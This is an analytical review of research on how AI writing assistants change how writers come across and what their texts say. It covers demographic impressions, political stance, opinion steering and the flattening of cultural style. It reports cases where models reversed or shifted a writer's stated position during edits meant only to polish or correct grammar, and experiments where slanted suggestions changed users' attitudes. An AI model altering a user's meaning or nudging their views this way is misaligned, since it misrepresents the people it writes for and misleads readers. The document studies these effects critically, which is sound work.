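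Even if the inference is right, a smaller gap may not change who wins a competition. If AI halved every difference between a hundred applicants' letters, the same ten would still be the best. The lower-rated applicants would benefit only if the employer had a minimum standard that more of them now met, or if the remaining differences were too small for the employer to notice. An applicant who didn't use AI would fall behind, and by the same reasoning a weak writer would lose more by not using it than a strong one would.

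Writers also don't always want to seem more confident. Some of those who seemed unconfident presumably were unsure, and an extra 18 points misrepresents them more than an extra 3 misrepresents somebody else. If members of one group hedge more than others, using AI would raise their apparent confidence more and also misrepresent them more.

### Money and minds

Ratings take little effort to give, so Röttger and colleagues also tested whether AI assistance affects what readers do. For both later experiments, they used 400 pairs of paragraphs in which the AI had worked from the writer's bullet points. After dropping pairs where the writer had preferred their own version, they took the 200 in which AI had changed readers' ratings most and the 200 in which it had changed them least.

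In the first experiment, 802 readers played a trust game. In each of four rounds a reader saw one paragraph, received 20p and decided how much of it to give to the author. The researchers told readers that they would triple this amount and that the author could then return some of it. Giving money was therefore a bet that a stranger would be fair. (The authors didn't really make any decisions, and the researchers paid readers one and a half times whatever they had given.)

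Readers gave 1.56p more, about 8% of the 20p, when the paragraph was AI-assisted. The same people wrote both the assisted and unassisted paragraphs, so readers were responding to the text and not to any difference in how trustworthy the authors were.

The second experiment measured persuasion by asking 7,996 readers for their position on a proposition, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after they read a paragraph about it. Each reader saw two AI-assisted paragraphs, two unassisted ones and a text on an unrelated subject such as coral reefs, which was used to measure how much answers changed when readers hadn't read about the proposition. The AI-assisted paragraphs were 1.41 points more persuasive than the unassisted ones.

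Part of this advantage may come from a firmer position rather than a better argument. The researchers counted a change of mind as positive if it went in the direction the paragraph seemed to favour. A writer with mixed feelings may produce a paragraph that barely favours either side, so it can hardly move readers towards one. If AI turns that paragraph into a clear statement of support, it becomes more persuasive, but it argues for something the writer only half believes.

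Both advantages were larger for the pairs in which AI had changed readers' ratings most, as one would expect if the distorted impression makes readers trust and believe AI-assisted writers. This isn't proof, because the researchers selected the high-distortion pairs rather than creating them at random. Given the compression, many of those pairs probably began with a weak paragraph, and AI may have improved its reasoning as well as readers' impression of its author. Because of the selection, 1.56p and 1.41 points are also averages over two extremes and may not describe a typical AI-assisted paragraph.

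The design suggests that writers whose ratings change most also gain the most trust, and compression suggests that these are often the writers who started with the lowest ratings. Both inferences are plausible, but these averages don't show whether women, older people or non-native speakers gain more trust than others.

### Readers and classifiers

The results from the classifiers of Sourati and colleagues and the readers of Röttger and colleagues overlap less than they seem to.

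| | Classifiers | Readers |
|---|---|---|
| Texts | Mostly long speeches, essays and social media posts, as the AI rewrote them | Short political paragraphs that writers could edit |
| Gender and age | More often "male" and "older" | Significant changes in both |
| Politics | More often "Democrat" | A more extreme stance on the proposition |
| Warmth | More agreeable, but less empathetic | Friendlier, more hopeful, less angry |
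| Education, income, race, first language | Not tested | Higher education and income, more often native speaker, slightly more often White |
| Accuracy | Lower, but above chance | Lower, compared with what writers said about themselves |

The clearest shared finding is that AI shifts how an author comes across in a particular direction, rather than just at random. The British study also shows that these shifts remain in text the writer has approved. The classifier study couldn't show this because nobody reviewed its rewritten texts.

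In one study a classifier predicted the speaker's party from a speech, while in the other readers judged how extreme a paragraph was on one issue. A writer could seem more extreme in either political direction, so the studies' political results neither confirm nor contradict each other.

The results for warmth differ between measures. Sourati and colleagues found that AI rewriting led classifiers to predict lower empathy but higher agreeableness, and British readers found AI-assisted writers friendlier. The empathy classifiers were trained on people's answers to a questionnaire, so a prediction of lower empathy means that the text resembles the writing of people with lower scores. An AI model could easily give a paragraph a pleasant tone while removing words that people with higher scores tend to use.

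A classifier is useful only if it identifies the author's real traits, but readers' impressions have consequences even when they are wrong. A landlord who thinks an applicant is well off will act on that belief. Reader results are therefore better evidence of how people treat a writer, while classifier results are better evidence of what information a text still contains.

Neither study fully settles how much information AI removes, because the kind of drift that misleads classifiers can also make readers less accurate. A useful test would measure whether readers' ratings correlate less with writers' descriptions of themselves when the writers use AI.

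AI can also make readers more accurate about writers on average but much less accurate about a minority. Suppose that 90 of 100 writers are native English speakers and that, before AI, readers judge 85% of the native speakers and 40% of the others to be native. These starting figures are invented. If AI multiplies the odds of being judged native by 4.1 for everyone, the shares rise to 96% and 73%. Readers then classify 89% of all writers correctly, up from 82.5%, but the share of non-native speakers they classify correctly falls from 60% to 27%.

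### Protection from prejudice, or a borrowed profile

Some of those non-native speakers would welcome the mistake. Sourati and colleagues note in passing that weaker identity cues might reduce surveillance and discrimination, though they didn't test this. A landlord who can't tell from an email that the applicant left school at 16, or learned English as an adult, can't hold it against them.

The British results support the first step of this argument for class and language, since readers thought AI-assisted writers were richer, better educated and more likely to be native speakers. They give little support for race, where the odds ratio was only 1.1. But that is an average over a sample that matched the UK population, so the effect could be larger among writers who aren't White.

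The later steps are less certain. The British readers saw only a paragraph, whereas a landlord usually sees a name and may hear an accent on the phone. Hiding a cue in the text helps only if the reader doesn't learn the same thing elsewhere. The experiments also didn't test whether mistaking a writer's background led readers to treat the writer better.

Röttger and colleagues see the same shift mainly as a danger. They warn that it could contribute to the "effacement of minority groups", because AI makes people sound like members of groups that already do well. The writers in their study generally disliked the idea of AI changing their apparent demographics. This was also an average, and people who expect prejudice may feel differently.

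Which view is more convincing depends on whether the reader has a good reason to know the writer's background. An employer hiring a bookkeeper doesn't need to know whether the applicant grew up poor, so hiding it doesn't hurt the employer and may help the applicant. But if a council asks residents about cuts to a bus service and the replies all seem to come from comfortable graduates, councillors may conclude that the people who depend on the bus didn't object. Those residents want the council to know their background, and their case is weaker without it.

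Any protection AI gives a writer against prejudice also depends on readers not suspecting its use. In *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025), 261 participants rated a fictitious author as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable when they learned that AI had written the text. A writer might therefore avoid prejudice against foreigners but face prejudice against people who use AI.

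Even without such a penalty, readers may learn that good writing no longer reveals much about its author. Bayes' rule shows how much a polished letter should change a reader's mind about whether the writer has a degree:

$$\frac{P(\text{degree} \mid \text{polished})}{P(\text{no degree} \mid \text{polished})} = \frac{P(\text{degree})}{P(\text{no degree})} \times \frac{P(\text{polished} \mid \text{degree})}{P(\text{polished} \mid \text{no degree})}$$

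The last fraction measures how strong the evidence is, and a value of 1 means the letter is worthless as evidence. If 60% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates write polished letters unaided, the value is 3. If everyone then uses AI and the odds of a polished letter rise by a factor of 5.3, the shares become 89% and 57%, and the value falls to about 1.6. An unpolished letter becomes stronger evidence that its writer is not a graduate, because non-graduates go from being twice as likely as graduates to send one to almost four times as likely.

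Röttger and colleagues suggest that employers may already distrust written applications and rely more on other signs of ability. If those signs are degrees and personal recommendations, the change would hurt capable people who have neither, because a well-written letter used to be one of the few ways they could show their ability.

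## Checking whether political opinions survive the assistance, and on which side

Readers may still understand a message if they overestimate the writer's schooling, but not if they misjudge the writer's opinion. An assistant can change the political opinion a text expresses, for example by turning a doubter's paragraph into firm support. It can also change what the writer thinks, in which case the text accurately expresses an opinion the assistant helped to form. Comparing the text with an unaided version reveals only changes to the text, so researchers have to ask writers for their opinions separately to detect a change of mind.

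### What happens to the argument

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. A randomly chosen 55 could use GPT-4o-mini however they liked, and the other 45, the control group, wrote alone. GPT-4o labelled each essay as for, against or neutral. The share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher in relative terms among people who had the assistant write much of their text than in the control group. An increase of that size would raise a share of 30%, for example, to about 51%.

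Participants chose how much to use the assistant, so random assignment doesn't make the groups in this comparison alike. The assistant wrote less than 40% of the essay for 28 of the 55 participants with access, which leaves 27 heavy users. People with no firm view on money may be more willing to let the assistant write the essay, and they might have written a neutral one without it. Comparing all 55 with the 45 in the control group would avoid this problem. If the other 28 wrote neutral essays as often as the control group, the increase in neutral essays among everyone with access would be about 34%, which could easily go undetected in a sample of 100.

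The researchers also surveyed participants about AI, creativity and their writing, but not about money, so the study can't show that the neutral essays misrepresented anyone. The heavy users did feel that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, though they were about as satisfied with their essays as the control group was.

In a second study, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021 and revised using an expert's comments. They gave the first drafts and the same comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku. On a computed measure, the students' revisions changed the essays' meaning slightly and in different directions, while the models' revisions changed it more and in the same direction, even when the models were told to correct only the grammar. One student had argued that "the perks do not outweigh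 the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready. Claude Haiku's grammar edit reversed the comparison, saying that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, and removed the "perhaps".

The researchers concluded that the models moved essays towards support for self-driving cars. That seems plausible, though they gave examples of changed conclusions but didn't count them. The shared direction in which the essays moved could also partly reflect a more formal style, which the computed measure may pick up.

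AI assistance may change expert opinions too. The same team compared about 18,000 peer reviews from ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, using papers that had one human review and one that a detector had classed as AI-generated. The average score was 4.43 in the AI reviews and 4.13 in the human ones. The study's abstract describes this as a full point, but the difference is 0.3. Paper quality can't explain the gap, since both kinds of review covered the same papers, but reviewers who break the rules by using AI may be more lenient anyway.

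Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, measured changes of position more directly. They took tweets and single-sentence arguments on 13 contested topics and had nine language models improve the tweets or turn the arguments into posts. Every model had instructions to keep the user's voice and meaning. A set of classifiers scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers subtracted the original score *x* from the new score *y*:

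$$\beta = y - x$$

The main analysis left out rewrites that took the opposite side from the original tweet, since a writer would probably not post them. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, still shifted the tweets significantly on all six topics. It moved them towards support for abortion, feminism, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. The other models' results were broadly similar, though a few were not significant.

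These shifts correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models expressed when asked for a statement. For example, the models' statements about atheism were favorable, but their edits shifted tweets against it. Testing a model's stated opinions is therefore a poor substitute for testing its edits.

Some texts change little when AI refines them. *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Mediated Communication on Bias and Information Loss* compared Chinese texts with versions refined by ChatGPT 4.0, Claude 3 Opus or Gemini Advanced, in two studies with samples of 572 and 420. ChatGPT slightly reduced emotional bias in non-academic texts (*r* = .18, a small effect), while Gemini increased bias in some cases. The studies found no significant effect on bias in academic texts or on answers to comprehension questions. The comprehension result is some reassurance that facts survive,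 but a reader can answer such questions correctly and still misjudge how strongly the author feels.

### More neutral texts, more extreme writers

The rise in neutral essays doesn't necessarily contradict the British experiment, in which AI made writers seem more extreme by an average of 4.5 points out of 100, because the two studies differ in ways that could easily produce opposite results.

| | Abdulhai and colleagues, essay trial | Röttger and colleagues |
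|---|---|---|
| Task | Discuss whether money leads to happiness | Explain an opinion on a political proposition |
| What the model received | Whatever the participant typed, sometimes just a request for the whole essay | The writer's agreement rating, reasons or full paragraph |
| What the researchers measured | A model's label for the text: for, against or neutral | Readers' impressions of the writer, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
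| Result | More neutral essays among heavy users | Writers seemed more extreme |

The most important difference is probably what the model was given. Suppose two people who both agree with a proposition at 65 out of 100 use the same assistant. One asks for an essay on the subject without giving an opinion, and the model writes a balanced essay at 50, which makes that person seem more neutral than they are. The other tells the model to argue in favour, and it writes a confident case that readers place at 72, which makes that person seem more extreme.

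The British data fit this explanation. Röttger and colleagues found that extremity increased most when the model worked from bullet points. A list of reasons for a view tends to leave out the doubts that a full paragraph would include, so the model's input contains arguments for the view and few qualifications.

The task and the measure probably contributed too. "Up to a point" is a more natural answer to a question about money and happiness than to a proposal for compulsory vaccination. A three-way label also can't show a change from mild to firm support, because both count as "for". Readers can notice that change, but they may also mistake confident, clear prose for a more extreme position.

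*CLEAR* (2025) found that Llama 3.1 tended to make the tone of arguments more neutral, but a change in tone can leave the political opinion intact. For example, a writer can call for the abolition of the monarchy in calm language.

Researchers could test the explanation by randomly choosing whether to tell the model the writer's position, then labeling the resulting texts and showing them to readers.

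### When suggestions change the writer's mind

In the experiments so far, the writer's opinion was supposed to stay fixed while the text changed. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues tested whether the opinion would change too in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). They asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers used hidden instructions to steer towards either praising or criticising social media. The model tended to follow writers who argued the other way, so the researchers inserted a further instruction just before the writer's latest sentence.

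Participants whose assistant favoured social media were about twice as likely as the control group to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. Haste explains only part of the effect, which persisted among people who spent four to six minutes on the post. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on these stated attitudes (*d* = 0.22) was less than half the effect on the writing (*d* = 0.5).

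Some of the same researchers then ran two more experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues published them in *Science Advances* in March 2026 as *Biased AI writing assistants shift users' attitudes on societal issues*. In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). One group saw suggestions from GPT-3.5 in favour of testing, another read a list of the model's arguments before writing, and a control group had no help.

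On a scale from 1 to 5, the attitudes of people who saw the suggestions were nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the control group's. Reading the list had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't explain the result. The roughly 30% who accepted no suggestions also shifted. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the model accepted fewer suggestions, so those who accepted none probably started further from the AI's position than the average participant, which makes their shift stronger evidence.

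In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms and fracking, and the suggestions came from GPT-4. People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier opinions towards the AI's position, while the control group didn't move.

The researchers warned some participants before they wrote that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards, but neither warning made a measurable difference to how far their opinions shifted. One possible reason is that people don't recognise the bias. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of participants who wrote with AI called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

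*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a more specific explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but the assistant had selected which ideas they saw. Someone with mixed feelings about fracking can sincerely agree with five points in its favour and never consider the objections, which a general warning of bias doesn't supply.

All these assistants had a deliberate slant, and the researchers measured attitudes soon after the writing. The experiments therefore show what a biased assistant can do, but not how much ordinary assistants have changed people's politics. Tsirtsis and colleagues studied edits by models without political instructions, but had no participants write with the models or read the edits.

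They did model what might follow if people on a social network read each other's edited posts. In the model, each person repeatedly averages their original opinion, with weight λ, and the opinions their contacts express. The AI pulls each expressed opinion towards a fixed point and leaves a share *m* of its original distance from that point. If everyone is equally stubborn and contacts influence each other equally, the eventual shift in average opinion is the AI's one-off shift multiplied by

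$$\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda + (1-\lambda)(1-m)}$$

With λ = 0.3 and *m* = 0.8, the multiplier is about 1.6. However weak the AI's pull, the multiplier can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, which is 2.3 when λ is 0.3 and 9 when it is 0.1. The multiplier can therefore be large only if people give their original views very little weight. In simulations on a real Twitter network, with 60% of users editing their posts about abortion with Gemma, the eventual shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off shift. These users always posted the AI's version, so the result is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

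### Left and right

An average change in extremity can conceal a large difference between the sides. Suppose an assistant makes every text firmer by *p* points but also moves every text β points towards "in favour". The change in how strongly each side comes across is then

$$E_{\text{for}} = p + \beta, \qquad E_{\text{against}} = p - \beta$$

If supporters seem *p* + β points more extreme and opponents *p* − β, the average effect is *p* and the difference between the two groups is 2β. For example, if *p* is 4.5 and β is 3 (an invented figure), supporters seem 7.5 points more extreme and opponents only 1.5. The British average, which came from propositions balanced between left and right, is compatible with either this pattern or equal effects.

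Few studies report results separately by the writer's politics. In the study of Congress by Sourati and colleagues, classifiers mislabeled AI-rewritten text by Republicans as Democratic more often than the reverse, but this may partly reflect the classifiers' unfamiliarity with AI text.

*Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) estimated how ChatGPT's release affected online authors. In the larger of its two samples for each side, hostility fell by about the same amount among liberal-leaning authors (0.0040) and conservative-leaning ones (0.0042). Toxicity fell significantly among conservative-leaning authors (by 0.0052) but not among liberal-leaning ones (0.0003). These two toxicity estimates differ by 0.0049, with a standard error of about 0.0035 if they are independent, which isn't good evidence that the effect was unequal.

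The most detailed figures come from the rewrites that Tsirtsis and colleagues excluded from their main analysis because they took the opposite side from the original text. The table shows how often this happened with Gemma 3 12B and with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model they tested. The researchers sorted texts by the position each took on the topic, not by the author's party. Left and right here follow the usual American division, with opposition to nuclear energy counted as left.

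| Topic | Left-leaning texts reversed, Gemma | Right-leaning texts reversed, Gemma | Left-leaning texts reversed, Luna | Right-leaning texts reversed, Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Climate change | 6.4% | 56.7% | 0.6% | 14.9% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Marijuana legalisation | 1.3% | 26.0% | 1.2% | 14.8% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
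| Abortion (tweets) | 1.7% | 16.6% | 0.9% | 5.6% |
| Hillary Clinton | 0.7% | 11.7% | 0.5% | 2.3% |
| Minimum wage | 1.8% | 10.2% | 1.2% | 8.2% |
| Donald Trump | 7.7% | 7.9% | 3.6% | 2.7% |
| Nuclear energy | 27.3% | 0.5% | 10.8% | 1.6% |
| Average of the ten | 4.8% | 24.4% | 2.2% | 10.1% |

On average, both models reversed right-leaning texts about five times as often as left-leaning ones. This fits what is known about the political positions in models' own writing. *IssueBench* (2025) tested eight models with writing requests on 212 political issues, and according to *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026), the models' positions were close to those of US Democrats rather than Republicans. But on nuclear energy, the models clearly reversed left-leaning texts more often, and they reversed texts by Trump's supporters and opponents about equally often.

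Tone, as well as politics, may explain why assistants reverse some opinions more often than others. One tweet mocked alarm about melting ice, with the hashtag "climatechangehoax". The model Ministral rewrote it as a sincere warning, perhaps because it failed to detect the sarcasm. If opponents of feminism or climate action are more often sarcastic or abusive on Twitter, an assistant that makes text earnest and pleasant will reverse the meaning of their tweets more often. This explanation is weaker for gun control and the death penalty, where the originals were single-sentence arguments, not tweets.

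The classifiers may also have mistaken a positive tone for support. When the researchers told Gemma to hold conservative or liberal views, the scores moved in the expected directions. This shows that the scores respond to politics, but not that they are accurate for polished text, and the researchers recommend repeating the work with human judges. Some reversals are unmistakable, though. For example, Llama 3.1 turned a tweet that called abortion murder into one with the hashtag "ProChoice".

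AI does not always favour the left, either. Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested the feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain other people's posts. They ran 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts through X's published instructions and had GPT-5.4 classify the 1,170 claims that Grok produced. Of the claims about pro-choice posts, 35% supported the post's position, compared with more than half for pro-life posts. The estimated gap was 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 9 to 38. When the researchers removed only the guideline to provide "truthful and based insights" that challenge mainstream narratives if necessary, the gap was no longer statistically significant. A company can therefore affect which side benefits by changing one sentence that users may never see.

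Models can also work better for traditional parties than for others, whether on the left or the right. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* describes research by Lerner and Yvon (2025) on machine translation of speeches in the European Parliament. The models translated speeches from the traditional parties of left and right better than those from the radical left, the far right and the Greens.

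How a slanted assistant affects people also depends on whether they agree with it. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, only 10% of participants who shared the model's opinion noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. Left-wing writers would probably accept more suggestions from a left-leaning assistant and notice the slant less, while right-wing writers would reject more and get less help. Based on the figures for GPT-5.6 Luna, someone arguing against gun control would have to catch and discard about one draft in five, compared with about one in 180 for someone arguing for it.

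## Comparing how hard different groups must work to keep their own style

Writers whose opinions an assistant tends to reverse must spend time catching and discarding its drafts. Writers whose culture or dialect differs from the assistant's usual style may face similar extra work. An Indian writer who types "My favourite festival is" and sees the suggestion "Christmas" can ignore it, correct it or accept it. Ignoring or correcting it takes effort, while accepting it changes the text. Researchers therefore need to measure both the effort and how much the text changes, because a group may save time only by giving up its own style.

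### The same suggestions for Indian and American writers

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had always lived in their own country. Each participant wrote three short texts in English about their favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and a fourth asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers chose these topics to bring out cultural differences. They randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to see suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o whenever they paused, while the others wrote without suggestions.

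The first food the model suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas, although the researchers hadn't told it to favour American answers. No Indian participant ended up writing about the first celebrity it suggested to them.

| Average per text | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from the AI | 53% | 42% |
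| Time without AI | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Time with AI | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Time saved | 35% | 30% |

Across the experiment, participants accepted 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw. The averages in the table are higher because a text with few suggestions counts as much as a text with many.

The difference in reliance seems to be real. Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues ran an adapted version of the experiment with 149 participants in *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), and the Indian participants again accepted more suggestions and relied more on the AI. Agarwal's team offers two possible reasons: suggestions are more useful to people writing in a second language, and Indians tend to trust AI more.

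### Accepting more and gaining less

A group can accept more suggestions than another and still benefit less. Suppose a writer sees *n* suggestions and accepts *k* of them. Reading each one takes *s* seconds. Accepting one saves *t* seconds of typing, but making it fit takes *f* seconds. The total time saved is

$$G = k(t - f) - ns$$

In an invented example, two writers each see 20 suggestions and spend half a second reading each one. Every suggestion they accept saves five seconds of typing. The first writer accepts four and changes none of them, so she saves a net 10 seconds. The second accepts five but spends two seconds fixing each one, so he saves only five.

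The second writer has suffered a quality-of-service harm, because the tool works less well for him. *The Role of Inclusion, Control, and Ownership in Workplace AI-Mediated Communication* (Kadoma, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2023) describes three forms of this harm: extra work, a smaller benefit and a feeling of alienation. His extra work is the ten seconds of fixing, and his smaller benefit is the five seconds he fails to gain. He may also start to feel alienated, as if the tool were meant for somebody else.

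Agarwal and colleagues concluded that Indian writers had suffered this kind of harm, but their evidence is weak. The Indians saved 28 seconds more per text than the Americans, with a 95% interval from 85 seconds more to 30 seconds less, so the true difference could favour either group. They based their conclusion instead on the Indians' lower "productivity per suggestion", which is a person's writing speed divided by the number of suggestions they accepted.

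This score can mislead because writing speed includes the words a person typed unaided. Suppose two people both speed up from 0.3 to 0.4 words per second, but one accepts four suggestions and the other accepts five. Their scores are 0.10 (0.4 ÷ 4) and 0.08 (0.4 ÷ 5), so the second person seems to have gained less, though both gained the same. The Indian participants were slower without AI and accepted more suggestions, and either difference would lower their score.

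A fairer measure is the time saved relative to the amount of AI text. Based on the averages in the table, Indians saved 1.9 seconds for each percentage point of AI text in their writing, and Americans saved 1.7. As a share of their unaided time, both groups saved about 0.7% per point. Neither calculation suggests that the AI helped Indians less than Americans.

The researchers also reported that Indians had to correct the AI more often, changing or deleting at least one accepted suggestion in 63.5% of texts, compared with 59.4% for Americans. They tested this difference by drawing 100 random samples from the same texts and treating each as a new observation, which made the result look far more certain than it was. With 144 Indian and 116 American texts, the difference of about 4 percentage points has a standard error of at least 6 points. People who accept more suggestions also have more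 chances to change one. The experiment shows that Indians relied more on the AI, but not that they worked harder for the same benefit.

### Diwali without the goddess

The evidence that the suggestions changed the writing is stronger. Agarwal and colleagues computed the similarity between every Indian text and every American text on the same topic. The average rose from 0.48 when both groups wrote without AI to 0.54 when both used it (*d* = 0.44). Texts also became more alike within each country, by similar amounts.

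Measures of this kind can mislead when texts differ in length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, cut the same 20,000 Reddit comments to various lengths. With one of the three language models they tried, average similarity rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. The Indian and American texts were of similar length with and without AI, so length probably doesn't explain the increase. But the significance test treated 6,960 comparisons between pairs of texts as independent, although the texts came from only 118 people.

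Two groups' writing can become more similar because one group changed or because both did. AI made the Indians' texts more like those of unaided Americans (*d* = 0.22) and the Americans' texts more like those of unaided Indians (*d* = 0.12). The researchers interpreted this as a stronger shift towards American writing, which fits the AI's suggestions of Christmas and pizza, but they didn't test whether the two effects differed. More of the Indians' text also came from the AI, so it would probably have changed more even if the model's writing had been equally different from both groups' own.

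The team also trained separate classifiers on unaided and assisted texts to tell Indian from American writing. Accuracy was 90.6% for unaided texts and 83.5% for assisted ones. For the emails to a boss, which don't mention festivals or food, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails. Unlike in the study of Congress, a lack of training on AI text can't explain the drop, because one classifier was trained on assisted texts. But there were only 65 assisted emails, so the size of the drop is very uncertain.

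Better grammar doesn't seem to be the main cause, since AI reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups, as measured by an automatic checker. Vocabulary changed differently in the two groups. Without AI, the Indians' vocabulary was less varied than the Americans', but with AI there was no significant difference.

Two accounts of Diwali show differences that the numbers may not capture. One Indian participant, writing alone, described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with family, lighting the house with earthen lamps and worshipping cows. Another, who wrote with the assistant, also mentioned lamps and fireworks, but left out worship and described the festival as a time of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations". The accounts of biryani differ in the same way. The unaided writer prepared it in the Malabar style with nutmeg and served it with raita, lemon pickle and date chutney.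 The assisted writer praised its "rich flavors and spices" and said that it melts in the mouth, a description that would fit many other dishes.

The researchers selected these examples, and different people wrote the two versions, so the examples don't show whether the assisted writers would have mentioned the goddess or the nutmeg without AI. The assistant's effect on what people chose to write about is also unclear. Three Indians who wrote with AI named sushi as their favourite food, and none who wrote without it did, but the share who chose Christmas barely changed (12.5% without AI and 13.9% with it).

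### When the assistant writes the whole email

Writers using autocomplete have to make a decision every few words, whereas those given a complete draft do most of their work afterwards, finding and changing whatever sounds wrong. Sakai, Shoda and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email*, studied the use of complete drafts with 86 Japanese and 89 American full-time employees, who wrote in their own languages.

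Each participant wrote three emails to an imagined supervisor: one asking a favour, one disagreeing and one refusing a task. They wrote the first email alone. For the other two, they could press a button to get an AI draft and then edit it. One draft was direct and the other indirect and apologetic. For example, in the direct request for leave to attend a friend's wedding, the sender explains that missing it "is truly not an option for me", while in the indirect version the sender apologises for "this selfish request".

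The researchers counted apologies, polite requests and other signs of an indirect style. Without AI, the Japanese used significantly more of them than the Americans. The table shows how far each group's emails moved from this starting point, and how much of the final email came from the draft.

| | Japanese, direct draft | Japanese, indirect draft | Americans, direct draft | Americans, indirect draft |
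|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average change, in signs per 100 words | 3.70 | 0.23 | 0.53 | 4.90 |
| Share of the final email from the draft | 87% | 90% | 95% | 94% |

Both groups changed much more when the draft was foreign to their usual style. This follows almost automatically from how much of the draft they kept. If a person would normally use *x* signs of indirectness, and keeps a share *r* of a draft that contains *D* of them, the change is roughly

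$$r(D - x)$$

When *r* is close to 1, the email ends up sounding like the draft, and the people who started furthest away change the most. The researchers' statistical model fits this account. For each extra sign in a person's unaided email, the change was 0.93 lower, which is close to the share of the draft that people kept. (Regression to the mean would also push this figure towards 1.)

Japanese participants kept slightly less of the direct draft than of the indirect one, so they may have worked a little harder on it. But the extra editing fell far short of restoring their usual style. When the assistant supplies a whole draft, the group whose style is further from the assistant's seems to lose more of its style but do only slightly more work.

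The experiment also found that an apologetic draft changed the Americans' emails at least as much as a blunt one changed the Japanese emails. The effect therefore doesn't require a Western model, and which group loses its style depends on the assistant's style.

The researchers picked the most contrasting drafts, so ordinary drafts would probably have smaller effects. When they prompted GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Japanese, the drafts averaged 10.5 signs of indirectness per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for English prompts. A Japanese employee who writes in Japanese would therefore usually get a draft that already leans towards Japanese habits, but an Indian who writes in English doesn't give the model the same information about style.

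People can also protect their style by refusing the AI draft, and Americans did this much more often. Only 64.0% of them generated both drafts, compared with 96.6% of the Japanese. Some who declined said they wanted to write how they really felt. The main results exclude everyone who didn't generate both drafts, so the American results come from people who were willing to use AI.

### Editing a draft back into one's own voice

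The employees were not told to make the drafts sound like themselves. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested how well people can do this when they try. The 81 participants in the analysis chose tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows or a letter of apology. They wrote some texts alone. For others, they gave notes to OpenAI's o4-mini and spent at least two minutes editing its draft to match their own style.

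A program that recognises authors by their style compared the edited texts with each person's unaided writing and with AI writing. For the tasks where participants rated personal style most important, editing raised the similarity to their own writing from 0.51 to 0.56 and lowered the similarity to AI writing from 0.73 to 0.69. The edited texts were still closer to the AI's style than to the writer's. They were also more similar to each other than texts people wrote alone.

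The participants, however, rated their edited texts as just as representative of their style as their unaided ones. They may have overlooked traces of AI that the program could detect, or those traces may not matter to people's sense of their own voice. The program may also have underestimated how well they kept their style, because it compared texts from different tasks, and the same person may write vows and apologies differently.

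Some of the edits suggest why certain groups could have to work harder to restore their own style. One participant changed American spellings to British ones, and another added words from a traditional Church of England eulogy. An American who wanted a secular eulogy could have skipped both edits.

Errors and odd punctuation can be part of a personal style too. One participant, who never put a space after a comma in their unaided writing, added two sentences to a draft, again leaving out the spaces and misspelling a word. The draft's similarity to their own writing rose from 0.57 to 0.80. When the researchers corrected the two sentences, it fell to 0.70, so a grammar checker would also have made the draft less like the participant's own writing.

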